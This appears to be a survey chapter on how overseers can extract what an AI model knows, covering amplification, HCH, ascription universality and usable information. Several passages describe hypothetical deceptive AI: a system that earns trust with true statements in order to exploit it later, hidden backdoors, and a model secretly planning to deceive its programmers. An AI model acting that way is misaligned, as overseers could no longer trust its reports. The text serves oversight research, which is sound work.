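A model that answers correctly after training may have already known the answer or may have learned it from the training. The blog and preference tasks don't separate these possibilities cleanly, because a model can learn general clues from the training examples and apply them to new ones. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, used facts that a model more or less has to know one by one. These were the identifying numbers of terms in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological terms. Knowing one term's number, such as GO:0005634 for "nucleus", is little help in working out another's.

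Before training, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi had Llama 3.1 8B produce 50 randomly sampled answers for each term. They counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one of the 50 was right. They then trained it on 400 terms for 20 passes through the data and tested it on 379 others that it had initially got wrong, using only its single most probable answer.

Only 22 of the 379 untrained terms (5.8%) became correct at any point. These were concentrated among the 40 terms of which the model had latent knowledge, with a negligible share among the 338 others. (The two groups total 378, not 379.) The hazard ratio was 13.67, meaning that among terms the model still had wrong, those with latent knowledge were about fourteen times as likely to become correct in the next stretch of training, after adjusting for how often the terms and their numbers appear in the literature. The ratio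 is an average, since the effect changed during training. It is also imprecise because so few terms became correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.39 to 42.59.

For these terms, training on other facts mostly made the model more likely to give an answer it already gave occasionally. The training seems unlikely to have taught those particular numbers, so this is about as clear a case of drawing out existing knowledge as one could expect. But the effect was limited, since most of the untrained terms never became correct.

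Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi got quite different results when they trained the model directly on 800 terms from a catalogue of human symptoms and traits. It learned 98% of the terms for which it had latent knowledge and 70% of those for which it had none. The second group took 11.4 passes on average, compared with 2.9 for the first. The model probably learned most of that 70% from the labels. However, the test for latent knowledge is imperfect, since a model that gives the right answer once in 500 attempts would usually fail it.

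Training can also make facts less accessible. The model initially got 43 of the Gene Ontology terms right, but it got 24 of these wrong at some point during training, and untrained terms were much more likely to become wrong. This exposes a weakness in the training standard, which counts a fact as accessible if *some* feasible run would produce a correct report of it. Two facts could both meet this standard even if every run that made the model report one correctly made it get the other wrong. An overseer who needs one reporter for many questions should require a single run that gets them all right.

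With about 2,000 training examples, the methods that Shrivastava and colleagues tested came close to matching fine-tuning on correct labels. With about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another ten percentage points, while the model's own labels mostly brought no further gain. They think the larger runs probably taught the model something new. If so, the PGR is ambiguous, because the ceiling, which Burns and colleagues describe as intuitively "everything the strong model knows", can also include things the model learned from the correct labels. A PGR of 0.7 could then mean that the student failed to report 30% of what it could have, or that it reported everything it knew.

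### Questions that somebody could label

All these experiments depend on correct answers that the researchers kept from the model. The researchers need these answers to compute the final score, and often use them earlier. Burns and colleagues report comparing their results with correct answers many times while developing their methods, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. Canavan and colleagues used correct answers to decide whether a high score from an unsupervised probe meant "true" or "false". The experiments therefore cover only questions that somebody could label, even when the simulated overseer could not.

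Trained reports can go beyond what a particular overseer knows. In the blog task, the five annotators were often wrong, but the bloggers had stated their own gender. For other questions, the answers come from specialists or become available later. An overseer could withhold such answers while training a reporter, then use them to learn much about how it handles questions that are hard but possible to check. Trusting the reporter about a SmartVault plan that nobody can label means assuming that a method that worked on questions with withheld answers also works when no answer is available.

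Burns and colleagues give a reason to doubt this assumption, besides the risk that future models will be good at imitating people. The text their models trained on probably contained questions similar to the test questions, along with human answers. Superhuman knowledge might never appear in text this way, and could be harder to draw out.

Canavan and colleagues also warn that a failure might go unnoticed. If an overseer used a label-free method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would miss, the method could follow the wrong feature for months, and nothing in its reports would reveal this until serious harm occurred. The method's confidence might not reveal the error either. When Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, the label-free and easy-to-hard methods were about as confident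 on the value judgements as on the mathematics.

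## What amplified humans could derive

Under an amplification standard, a fact that a model uses is accessible if a large enough organisation of assisted humans would arrive at it. Suppose a model is asked for an original story and copies one from an obscure book. No single overseer could read every book the model might have copied, but an organisation could give each book to a different person. The copying is therefore accessible if the organisation has the book. Amplification adds labour and reasoning but no new observations, so if the book survives only in the model's training data, the organisation needs that data too.

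### Amplification, distillation and HCH

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train a model on the work of such an organisation. A person $H$ breaks a question $Q$ into subquestions, copies of the current model $X$ answer them, and the person uses their answers to answer $Q$. This step is called amplification, and $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ stands for the person and the copies working together. In distillation, $X$ learns to predict the team's final answers, so that it can give them without the person or the subquestions. Iterated amplification repeats both steps with the improved model. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares the person to a chief executive, who gets far more done by delegating to a large team.

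At first $X$ answers at random and is no help to the person, so it learns only what one person can answer alone. The person can then split slightly harder questions into ones that $X$ has learned to answer, and $X$ learns to answer the harder ones too. The process has no outside measure of correctness, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the person chooses subquestions and combines the results.

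Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 arrows. The model learned them almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. Amplification took tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. A hand-written algorithm split the questions because, according to OpenAI, where the researchers worked, using a human would have introduced complications. The experiments show that the training loop can work, but leave open whether people can break real problems into useful parts.

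If the loop ran forever and every distillation were perfect, the result would be HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which Christiano described in 2016. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes $\text{Amp}(M)$ for a human who answers questions with access to a model $M$. In that notation, HCH is a fixed point:

$$\text{HCH} = \text{Amp}(\text{HCH}).$$

An amplified human can be pictured as a tree, in which the person at the top can put questions to copies of themselves, who can put questions to further copies, and so on. If everyone passes the question on unchanged, no one ever answers it. The tree can make progress if each person answers what they can and splits up the rest, as when someone asked to prove a theorem requests proofs of three lemmas. The equation that defines this arrangement may also have bad solutions. One commenter imagined a "universal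 answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer, so that it spreads up the whole tree.

It is hard to guess what even a finite tree could do. A tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can ask ten subquestions, contains about 1.1 billion days of work. In a discussion of HCH, one participant thought this might be roughly enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. Another pointed out that nobody can become fluent in calculus in a day.

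A large tree could also carry out a neural network's arithmetic by hand, with each person multiplying two numbers. If the network were the SmartVault's predictor, the tree would reproduce the predicted footage exactly, but nobody in it would have learned anything about the diamond. So the organisation has to end up at least as well informed as the model, not just able to run the same computation. Christiano tried to define what being "at least as well informed" means.

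### Ascription universality

In early 2019 Christiano proposed a property called ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answering system $A$, such as HCH, has this property if $A$ is better informed than any sufficiently simple computation $C$, such as a trained predictor. He chose an awkward name partly to signal that the definition was preliminary.

Comparing $A$ with $C$ requires a way to find out what each one believes. Christiano finds out what $A$ believes by asking it. If $A$ answers "probably" when asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes, he takes that as its belief. This method would misjudge the beliefs of a system that lied or used a language the questioner didn't understand, but an overseer can't use beliefs that $A$ won't state.

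Asking $C$ what it believes doesn't work, because it may not answer, or may not answer honestly. So Christiano considers every reasonable procedure for ascribing beliefs to it. One could give a chess program a position, assume that it is trying to win, and infer its beliefs about the game from its move. One could also look at how a program's behaviour depends on the facts. If it outputs 1 for a prime number, and would have output 0 had the number been composite, one might say that it knows the number is prime. One can also ascribe beliefs to a single part of a computation. $A$ has to compete with the beliefs from all of these procedures.

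A procedure is reasonable, in Christiano's rough sense, if it doesn't do the hard work itself. Someone could ascribe a belief in Fermat's Last Theorem to a program that prints "yes" in answer to every question, but all the knowledge would come from that person. Christiano's semi-formal definition of accessibility, written the following year, has the same loophole.

The next step is to define when one set of beliefs is better than another. Requiring $A$ to be more accurate about every quantity would be too strict, because the worse-informed party sometimes makes a lucky guess. Learning something true can also make a person less accurate about something else. For example, someone who sees a neighbour carrying an umbrella will expect rain, but it may stay dry.

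Christiano instead relies on the judgement of a third party, such as the overseer. Let $\mathbb{E}$ be the overseer's expectations, $\mathbb{E}_1$ those of $A$, and $\mathbb{E}_2$ those that some procedure ascribes to $C$. Then $\mathbb{E}_1$ *dominates* $\mathbb{E}_2$ from the overseer's viewpoint if

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_1, \mathbb{E}_2)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_1, \mathbb{E}_2)\big]$$

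for every bounded quantity $X$ and every "nice" property $\Phi$. Here $\Phi$ is whatever the overseer has learned about the two sets of beliefs, and "nice" means roughly that it concerns finitely many estimates, each known to within some margin. In plain words, no matter what the overseer learns about the beliefs of $A$ and $C$, the overseer's best estimate of $X$ is whatever they expect $A$'s estimate to be.

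For example, let $X$ be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it isn't. HCH puts the probability that it's there at 90%, and a reasonable procedure ascribes a belief of 5% to the predictor. If the owner learns both figures and settles on 90%, the condition holds in this instance. If the predictor's 5% instead lowers the owner's estimate to 40%, the owner thinks the predictor has information that HCH missed, and HCH doesn't dominate the predictor.

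$A$ *epistemically dominates* $C$ if its stated beliefs dominate those any reasonable procedure ascribes to $C$. No single system could do this for every computation, because some computation is always more sophisticated than the system. Christiano therefore uses a family of systems $A[C]$ whose resources grow with the complexity of $C$. The family is ascription universal if $A[C]$ epistemically dominates $C$ for every $C$. He would like $A[C]$ to be only slightly more powerful than $C$. In a later argument, he assumes that HCH with a budget of $kN$ dominates anything HCH could simulate with a budget of $N$.

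$A[C]$ has an idealised version and a practical one. In the idealised version, it depends only on how complex $C$ is, so $A$ is the same for any two equally complex computations. This $A$ can use perfect optimisation, as in a debate between perfect debaters who always find the best argument. In the practical version, real optimisers are limited, so $A$ may use $C$ itself as a hint. Debaters might share the network's weights and activations throughout its training, or the people in HCH might have tools for interpreting it. Christiano didn't expect a practical system to be universal unless its idealised counterpart was, and thought all his practical suggestions needed further mechanisms.

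In practice, whether an overseeing organisation could work out what a model knows depends partly on how well its members can see inside the model, not just on how many members it has.

### Three kinds of predictor

Christiano tests the idea on computations $C$ that search through many programs until they find one, $f$, that correctly answers a set of historical questions, and then use $f$ to answer new ones. This is a simplified picture of machine learning, and the difficulty depends on what kind of program $f$ is.

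In the easiest case, $f$ makes short deductions from axioms. Suppose it predicts whether poker players are bluffing, using the rules of poker and the axiom that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. If the people in HCH can see the historical data, they can work out how probable those data would be if the axioms were true, and apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{axioms} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid \text{axioms}) \, P(\text{axioms}).$$

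If the axioms explain the data much better than the alternatives, HCH will come to believe them. It can then repeat the deductions and reach every conclusion that $f$ reaches.

In the next case, $f$ runs a physical simulation. HCH can learn that the simulation is accurate in the same way as before, and can run it too. But suppose $f$ simulates a room containing Alice and Bob, atom by atom. One might reasonably ascribe to $C$ many beliefs about what Alice and Bob are doing, even though the simulation contains only the positions of atoms. To match those beliefs, HCH needs what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, which relates low-level facts to high-level ones, such as "atoms arranged like this are a person sitting down".

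HCH would have to search for bridging hypotheses and keep those that explain facts it already knows about the room. Christiano hopes this search won't be much harder than finding the simulation. The simulation succeeded by explaining high-level observations, so it must already encode part of the correspondence. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests amplifying an overseer in a similar way, by providing a translation from the model's concepts into the human's. A correct translation removes the ambiguity in the overseer's feedback. However, that analysis assumes the translation is available, while HCH would have to discover it.

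The hardest case is a predictor that reasons in a way nobody would think of. Christiano's example forecasts whether the stock market will go up today, using a large table of numbers $M$. The rows and columns correspond to yes-or-no facts $X_0, X_1, X_2, \dots$, where $X_0$ is the fact to forecast. If the entry $M_{ij}$ is the probability that $X_i$ and $X_j$ are both true, the table has to satisfy certain constraints:

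- If the context establishes that $X_1$ is true, then $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both true exactly when $X_2$ is, so $M_{12} = M_{22}$.
- If $X_1$ and $X_2$ together imply $X_3$, then $M_{12} \le M_{13}$.
- No weighted sum of the facts can have a negative average square, so $M$ must be what mathematicians call positive semidefinite.

Many tables satisfy all of these conditions. The program picks the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from the whole table, and outputs $M_{00}$ as the probability that the market will rise.

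If these forecasts are consistently good, HCH can easily learn that and then trust $M_{00}$ without knowing why the method works. But the table has thousands of other entries, and some may be accurate estimates of facts that matter more than the stock market. The program doesn't contain labels showing which fact belongs to which row. Even if HCH guesses the correspondence, the record of market forecasts doesn't directly show that the other entries are reliable.

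Christiano knows of an argument that this method should tend to produce accurate beliefs, but he doesn't want $A$ to depend on it. Finding the argument could be much harder than finding the program, and a version people could follow might be far longer. Some good methods may have no such argument. He thinks HCH would have to infer from the program's success what the table means.

Christiano suggests that the right correspondence explains two things at once. If tables with larger determinants really do describe the world better, that explains both why the forecasts are accurate and why the program's constraints make sense when applied to real facts. Under a wrong correspondence, these would be separate coincidences, so someone who prefers simple explanations should favour the right one. He calls this speculative and says he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that would apply here.

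He is more hopeful about computations that *design* a new method, much as a programmer writes code and trusts it after a little testing. The designer has reasons to expect the method to work, and if HCH dominates the designer, HCH has those reasons too.

### Insight without an explanation

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* doubts that an organisation of people who exchange explicit arguments could match a mind that works by intuition. Its example is a puzzle once posed to the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. The houses on a street are numbered from 1 to $n$, with $n$ between 50 and 500, and the solver must find the house for which the numbers to its left add up to the same total as the numbers to its right.

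HCH could easily solve this. A different person could check each possible value of $n$, and the person with 288 would report that house 204 works, since the house numbers on each side add up to 20,706. Ramanujan, however, replied with a continued fraction that gives every solution for streets of any length, and said that the answer had come to his mind. Later mathematicians have verified most of his results, but none, so far as the post's writer knows, has reasoned as he did. If a theorem-proving AI worked like Ramanujan, the people in HCH might be able to check its results without being able to derive them.

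One reply is that HCH may use an intuition because it works. The people in HCH could note that the theorem-prover has always been right and accept its next claim on that basis, as they might accept $M_{00}$. They need to do more only if its internal workings imply further facts that the track record doesn't support. The worst case is a system that makes true statements to earn people's trust and plans to exploit that trust later. Its record would look perfect, and dominating the system would require knowing about the plan.

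A commenter objected that the record is equally consistent with the system being right in general and with it being right only in cases people can check. Unless the first hypothesis is much more probable at the outset, the record will leave people nearly undecided. The commenter also suspected that understanding how such a system works could take far more than $k$ times its own budget, perhaps more than any polynomial amount. Nobody has settled this. If the commenter is right, ascription universality loses much of its appeal, because it would count facts as accessible that only an astronomically large organisation could work out.

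### Whose trust counts, and which beliefs

The dominance condition depends on whose expectations $\mathbb{E}$ represents. That person must adopt $A$'s estimates over their own, so $A$ must know everything they know. Christiano notes that a debate he judged might be universal from his viewpoint, but one judged by Alice couldn't be unless he believed that Alice knew everything he did. Similarly, an AI company's engineers might be satisfied that a system captures everything their model knows, while a user with different beliefs might not be.

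Trust can also be misplaced. If the owner and everyone in HCH wrongly believe that nobody can tamper with the camera, the owner may go on trusting HCH whatever the predictor appears to believe. Christiano accepts this because he wants the property to remove a particular reason for worry. If a model proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor, dominance means that the overseer doesn't expect the model to know of a working backdoor that $A$ has missed, though this doesn't guarantee that the design is safe. The condition is still demanding, because the overseer must keep trusting $A$ after learning any nice fact about the two sets of beliefs.

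Christiano says the notion of a reasonable procedure is the least formal part of the definition. *Nuances with ascription universality* (Hubinger, 2019) shows one way it could go wrong. In its example, a system that is secretly working out how to deceive its programmers is replaced with a lookup table that gives the same outputs as the system. The table does no reasoning, so a procedure that examines only its internal workings finds no hidden beliefs, even though the table's outputs are just as deceptive. Distillation could produce something like this by accident. Christiano replied that the table itself is easy to dominate, and that $A$ should have to dominate the training process that produced it. An organisation might therefore have to understand how a model was produced as well as what it contains.

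Another commenter questioned whether anyone can infer beliefs from behaviour. If a chess program gives up a pawn, it may be trying to win and believe that the attack is worth a pawn, or it may be trying to pass for a human and believe that a human would blunder here. The move fits both accounts, so an observer who chooses one is assigning beliefs to the program rather than discovering them. Christiano avoids this choice by requiring $A$ to compete with every reasonable ascription, and expects the crazier ones to be easier to beat. But someone still has to decide which ascriptions are reasonable, and that decision can change whether a fact counts as accessible.

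By 2020 Christiano did not find it very plausible that amplification or debate could solve the problem alone. He expected amplification to miss some knowledge, which the distilled models would then also lack. His example was the question of which action would best position him to flourish over the long term. The answer depends on which technologies are valuable, what the political situation is, and whether anyone is manipulating him. A model might handle all of these using internal features shaped by trial and error, and there might be no chain of subquestions that could reconstruct those features. He still considered iterated amplification the best concrete strategy available at the time.

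### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

HCH is an idealisation, but researchers can test whether real people can learn knowledge that a model acquired without them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, using a chess system that had learned entirely by playing against itself and was much stronger than any person.

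"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" looked for directions in AlphaZero's hidden states that distinguish the line of play it chose from worse lines it had considered. The researchers called these directions concepts and kept only those that were teachable and new. To test teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves in such positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and checked whether it improved on other examples. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test novelty, they checked that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

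Four grandmasters, whom Schut and colleagues thank by name in their 2023 preprint, then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player received three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. Players first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

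| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square from which a pawn could immediately chase it away. The grandmaster had put the bishop on a more natural square. After seeing the continuation, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever", because the pawn's advance spoils one of Black's plans and gives White's pawns a target. According to the researchers, the advance also leaves the black king vulnerable, which allows White to sacrifice the queen in one continuation.

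Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four participants and no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The teaching may also have simply encouraged the players to look for strange moves, though grandmasters do that anyway. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

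The result suggests that at least some of what AlphaZero has learned is within reach of the best human players. It can't show how much, because the researchers had discarded nearly all the concepts they found, and even after the teaching the players' answers differed from AlphaZero's on more than half of the puzzles. Unlike the people in HCH, the grandmasters learned from examples, using intuitions built up over many years. Nobody broke the problem into subquestions or explained the concepts in words, and Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. A tree of people who each have one day might contain nobody able to learn the way the grandmasters did.

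Go players have had much longer to learn from a stronger machine. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that human play improved in the years after AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as players broke away from traditional strategies. It adds that newer models can explain their moves in English, which should make learning from them easier. Players can test such an explanation in their own games, even if it isn't the model's real reason for the move, because following bad advice eventually loses games.

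## Information that a limited observer can use

Usable information measures how much better an observer with limited abilities predicts one thing after seeing another, so it can describe partial success. For example, after studying AlphaZero's moves, four grandmasters predicted more of them than before but still missed over half. A yes-or-no definition would have to call AlphaZero's ideas either accessible or inaccessible to these players.

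### Information that nobody can decode

The standard measure of information comes from Claude Shannon's theory of 1948. For an unknown fact $Y$, the entropy

$$H(Y) = \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P(Y)]$$

measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after someone sees $X$, the mutual information between them is

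$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

If a diamond is equally likely to be in any of eight rooms, four on each of two floors, its location has 3 bits of entropy. A note that gives the floor leaves 2 bits, so the note carries 1 bit of information about the location.

Alex Flint considered mutual information as a definition of knowledge in a series of posts that began with *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021). He imagines a shipping container holding a computer that locates an object with its camera and stores the location. The mutual information between the computer and the location rises, as it should. But light from the object also falls on everything else in view, such as the computer's case or a rock, and each photon may disturb an electron or break a chemical bond. The rock gradually accumulates a lot of information about the object's location that nobody can use.

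A commenter objected that many other influences also leave marks on a rock. An observer who doesn't know what those influences were may be unable to learn anything from the marks, even with unlimited computing power. In that case the mutual information really is low. The objection weakens the rock example but doesn't apply to the encryption example.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, describe encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal the plans. With RSA, a common encryption system, the original text and the encrypted text determine each other, so they have the same mutual information with everything, though only the original is readable. A one-time pad, which scrambles each message with a fresh random key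 of the same length, reduces the mutual information to zero. An eavesdropper without the keys can't read either kind of encrypted message, even though the RSA messages keep all the mutual information of the original text and the one-time pad messages keep none.

Mutual information also makes it look pointless to examine a model's computations. According to a theorem called the data processing inequality, no function $t$ can increase it:

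$$I(t(X);Y) \leq I(X;Y).$$

A network with fixed weights computes its hidden states from its input, so those states can't have more mutual information with the diamond's location than the input has. By this measure, a SmartVault owner who already has the raw sensor data gains no information from the predictor.

### Predictive families

Xu and colleagues replace the all-powerful observer with one who may use only certain prediction rules. A rule $f$ takes an observation $x$, or the symbol $\varnothing$ for no observation, and returns a probability $f[x](y)$ for each possible value $y$ of $Y$. The set of allowed rules is the predictive family $\mathcal{V}$.

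The family has to satisfy one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance: the observer may always ignore the observation. If some rule in $\mathcal{V}$ ever returns the probabilities $P$, then $\mathcal{V}$ must also contain a rule $f'$ that returns $P$ regardless:

$$f'[x] = f'[\varnothing] = P \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Many machine learning models satisfy this because setting some of their weights to zero makes them disregard the input.

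To score a rule, take $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the true answer. This log loss is 0 for certainty, 1 bit for 50%, and about 3.3 bits for 10%. The conditional $\mathcal{V}$-entropy is the lowest average loss that rules in the family can reach or come arbitrarily close to, with and without the observation:

$$H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big], \qquad H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid \varnothing) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big].$$

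The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, from $X$ to $Y$ is the difference:

$$I_\mathcal{V}(X \to Y) = H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X).$$

This quantity is never negative, and it is zero if $X$ and $Y$ are independent. Both properties depend on optional ignorance. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are independent coin tosses, and the only available rule assigns 50% to each outcome of $Y$ without an observation but 90% to $Y$ matching $X$ after observing $X$. The average loss is 1 bit without the observation and about 1.74 bits with it, so the "information" would be −0.74 bits. Optional ignorance lets the observer ignore $X$ and keep the loss at 1 bit.

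If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, the best one returns the true probabilities, and $\mathcal{V}$-information equals Shannon mutual information. Another choice of $\mathcal{V}$ gives a familiar statistic. Let $Y$ be a number, and let each rule predict it with a bell curve of variance ½ whose centre $\mu$ is a linear function of $X$. With natural logarithms, the log loss is the squared error $(Y-\mu)^2$ plus a constant. The constant cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

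$$I_\mathcal{V}(X \to Y) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathbb{E}[(Y-\mu)^2] = R^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(Y),$$

where $\mu$ now comes from the best linear formula and $R^2$, the coefficient of determination, is the share of the variance it explains. When Zhang's linear formula explained 85% of the variation in the Breakout ball's horizontal position, that figure was therefore an estimate of $\mathcal{V}$-information for a linear observer, up to a scaling factor.

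### Exclusive-or

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1. Their exclusive-or, $Y$, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Anyone who sees both bits and can apply any rule to them knows $Y$ for certain, so together they carry 1 bit of Shannon information about $Y$.

Now restrict the observer to logistic rules, which turn a weighted sum into a probability:

$$P(Y=1 \mid x_1, x_2) = \sigma(b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

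With every weight at zero, the rule always predicts 50% and has an average log loss of 1 bit, the same as an observer who sees nothing. A small increase in $w_1$ changes the prediction only when $x_1 = 1$. $Y$ is 1 in half of those cases and 0 in the other half, so the change helps and hurts equally. Small changes to $w_2$ and $b$ also help and hurt equally. Because the average log loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the weights, a point where no small change reduces it must be the minimum. The best logistic rule therefore has a loss of 1 bit, and the $\mathcal{V}$-information is 0.

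Next, we give the observer the product $x_1 x_2$ as a third input and consider the weighted sum $k(2x_1 + 2x_2 - 4x_1x_2 - 1)$, with $k > 0$.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1x_2$ | Weighted sum | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $-k$ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | $k$ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $k$ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $-k$ | 0 |

The sum is positive exactly when $Y$ is 1, so the rule always assigns probability $\sigma(k)$ to the right answer. Its gain over guessing is $1 - \log_2(1+e^{-k})$ bits, which is 0.55 for $k=1$, 0.93 for $k=3$ and 0.99 for $k=5$. No single rule gains the full bit, but the gain approaches 1 bit as $k$ grows, so the $\mathcal{V}$-information is now 1 bit. The Shannon information was already 1 bit, because the two bits determine the product.

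### Processing and direction

The extra input raised the usable information from 0 to 1 bit, so the data processing inequality fails for $\mathcal{V}$-information. Xu and colleagues make the same point about decryption. If $t$ decrypts a message and $\mathcal{V}$ is a class of language-processing functions, then $I_\mathcal{V}(t(X) \to Y)$ is greater than $I_\mathcal{V}(X \to Y)$, which is close to zero. *Data Checklist* (2024) denies that such gains violate the inequality, since processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly verbal, because the inequality remains true of Shannon information and no analogous theorem holds for $\mathcal{V}$-information. This makes $\mathcal{V}$-information a better fit than Shannon information for oversight, where people hope that a model has already done work they couldn't do themselves.

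Two variables carry the same amount of Shannon information about each other, but the amount of usable information can differ by direction. Multiplying two large primes is easy, while recovering them from their product may be infeasible. Cryptographers call a function $h$ one-way if it is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Xu and colleagues point out that for an observer who can use any polynomial-time rule, $X$ carries far more usable information about $h(X)$ than $h(X)$ carries about $X$.

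In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observed such a gap in practice. They used rule 30, a cellular automaton that is believed to be hard to run backwards. It consists of a row of cells that switch on or off at each step depending on their own state and their neighbours'. A network trained to predict the row eight steps later reached the lowest possible loss. One trained to recover the starting row from the later one consistently had a loss above that minimum, even though the Shannon information is the same in both directions.

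### Single cases and prior knowledge

Usable information is an average, but an overseer often cares about one case. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define a pointwise version. If $g$ is the best rule without the observation and $g'$ the best rule with it, then

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y).$$

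The average of these values over all cases is the $\mathcal{V}$-information. A single value can be negative, meaning the observation made the true answer look less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical. For "Wash you!", which the dataset labels ungrammatical, the value was −4.6 bits, so the model gave that label about one twenty-fourth of the probability it had given without reading the sentence. Some of the sentences with the lowest values were mislabeled.

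The pointwise value also depends on where a case comes from. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of "That was great!", which could be a restaurant review or a film review. The best rules for the two kinds of review differ, so the same sentence can have different values for the same observer.

An overseer usually knows something already and wants to know what a further observation would add. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed a conditional version for classifiers trained on hidden states. If $B$ is what the observer already has, then

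$$I_\mathcal{V}(X \to Y \mid B) = H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid B) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid B, X).$$

Measuring two sources separately and subtracting can understate what one adds to the other. A word alone usually determines its part of speech, because few words are ambiguous. A second source that resolved only the ambiguous words would look much less informative than the word itself, although it supplies exactly the information the word lacks. In the extreme case where $Y$ is the exclusive-or of $X_1$ and $X_2$, an observer with unrestricted rules gets no information about $Y$ from $X_1$ alone, but gets a full bit from it when $X_2$ is already known.

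For the SmartVault's owner, $B$ might be the footage and the planned actions, and $X$ the reporter's answer. If the reporter is a human simulator, the footage and the plan determine its answer, so the answer's conditional Shannon information is zero. The answer's conditional $\mathcal{V}$-information can still be positive, because the owner may not have time to work it out themselves. A positive value therefore doesn't show that the reporter is using the predictor's own estimate.

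### Measuring it from data

Researchers rarely know the true probabilities, so they estimate $\mathcal{V}$-information from examples. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the estimate $\hat I_\mathcal{V}$ that replaces the expectations in the definition with averages over $N$ examples. If every log-probability lies between $-B$ and $B$ (here a number, not prior knowledge), then with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

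$$\big|I_\mathcal{V} - \hat I_\mathcal{V}\big| \leq 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{G}_\mathcal{V}) + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The set $\mathcal{G}_\mathcal{V}$ contains the log-probability functions of the rules in $\mathcal{V}$, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well those functions can match random noise. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving the error takes four times as much data. The guarantee can be loose, since for $B=5$ and 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 0.27 nats (a nat is roughly 1.44 bits) with ten thousand examples and about 0.03 with a million. Still, Shannon information is harder to estimate when the variables have many dimensions. Xu and colleagues mention a popular estimator whose estimates can never exceed the logarithm of the number of examples in a batch.

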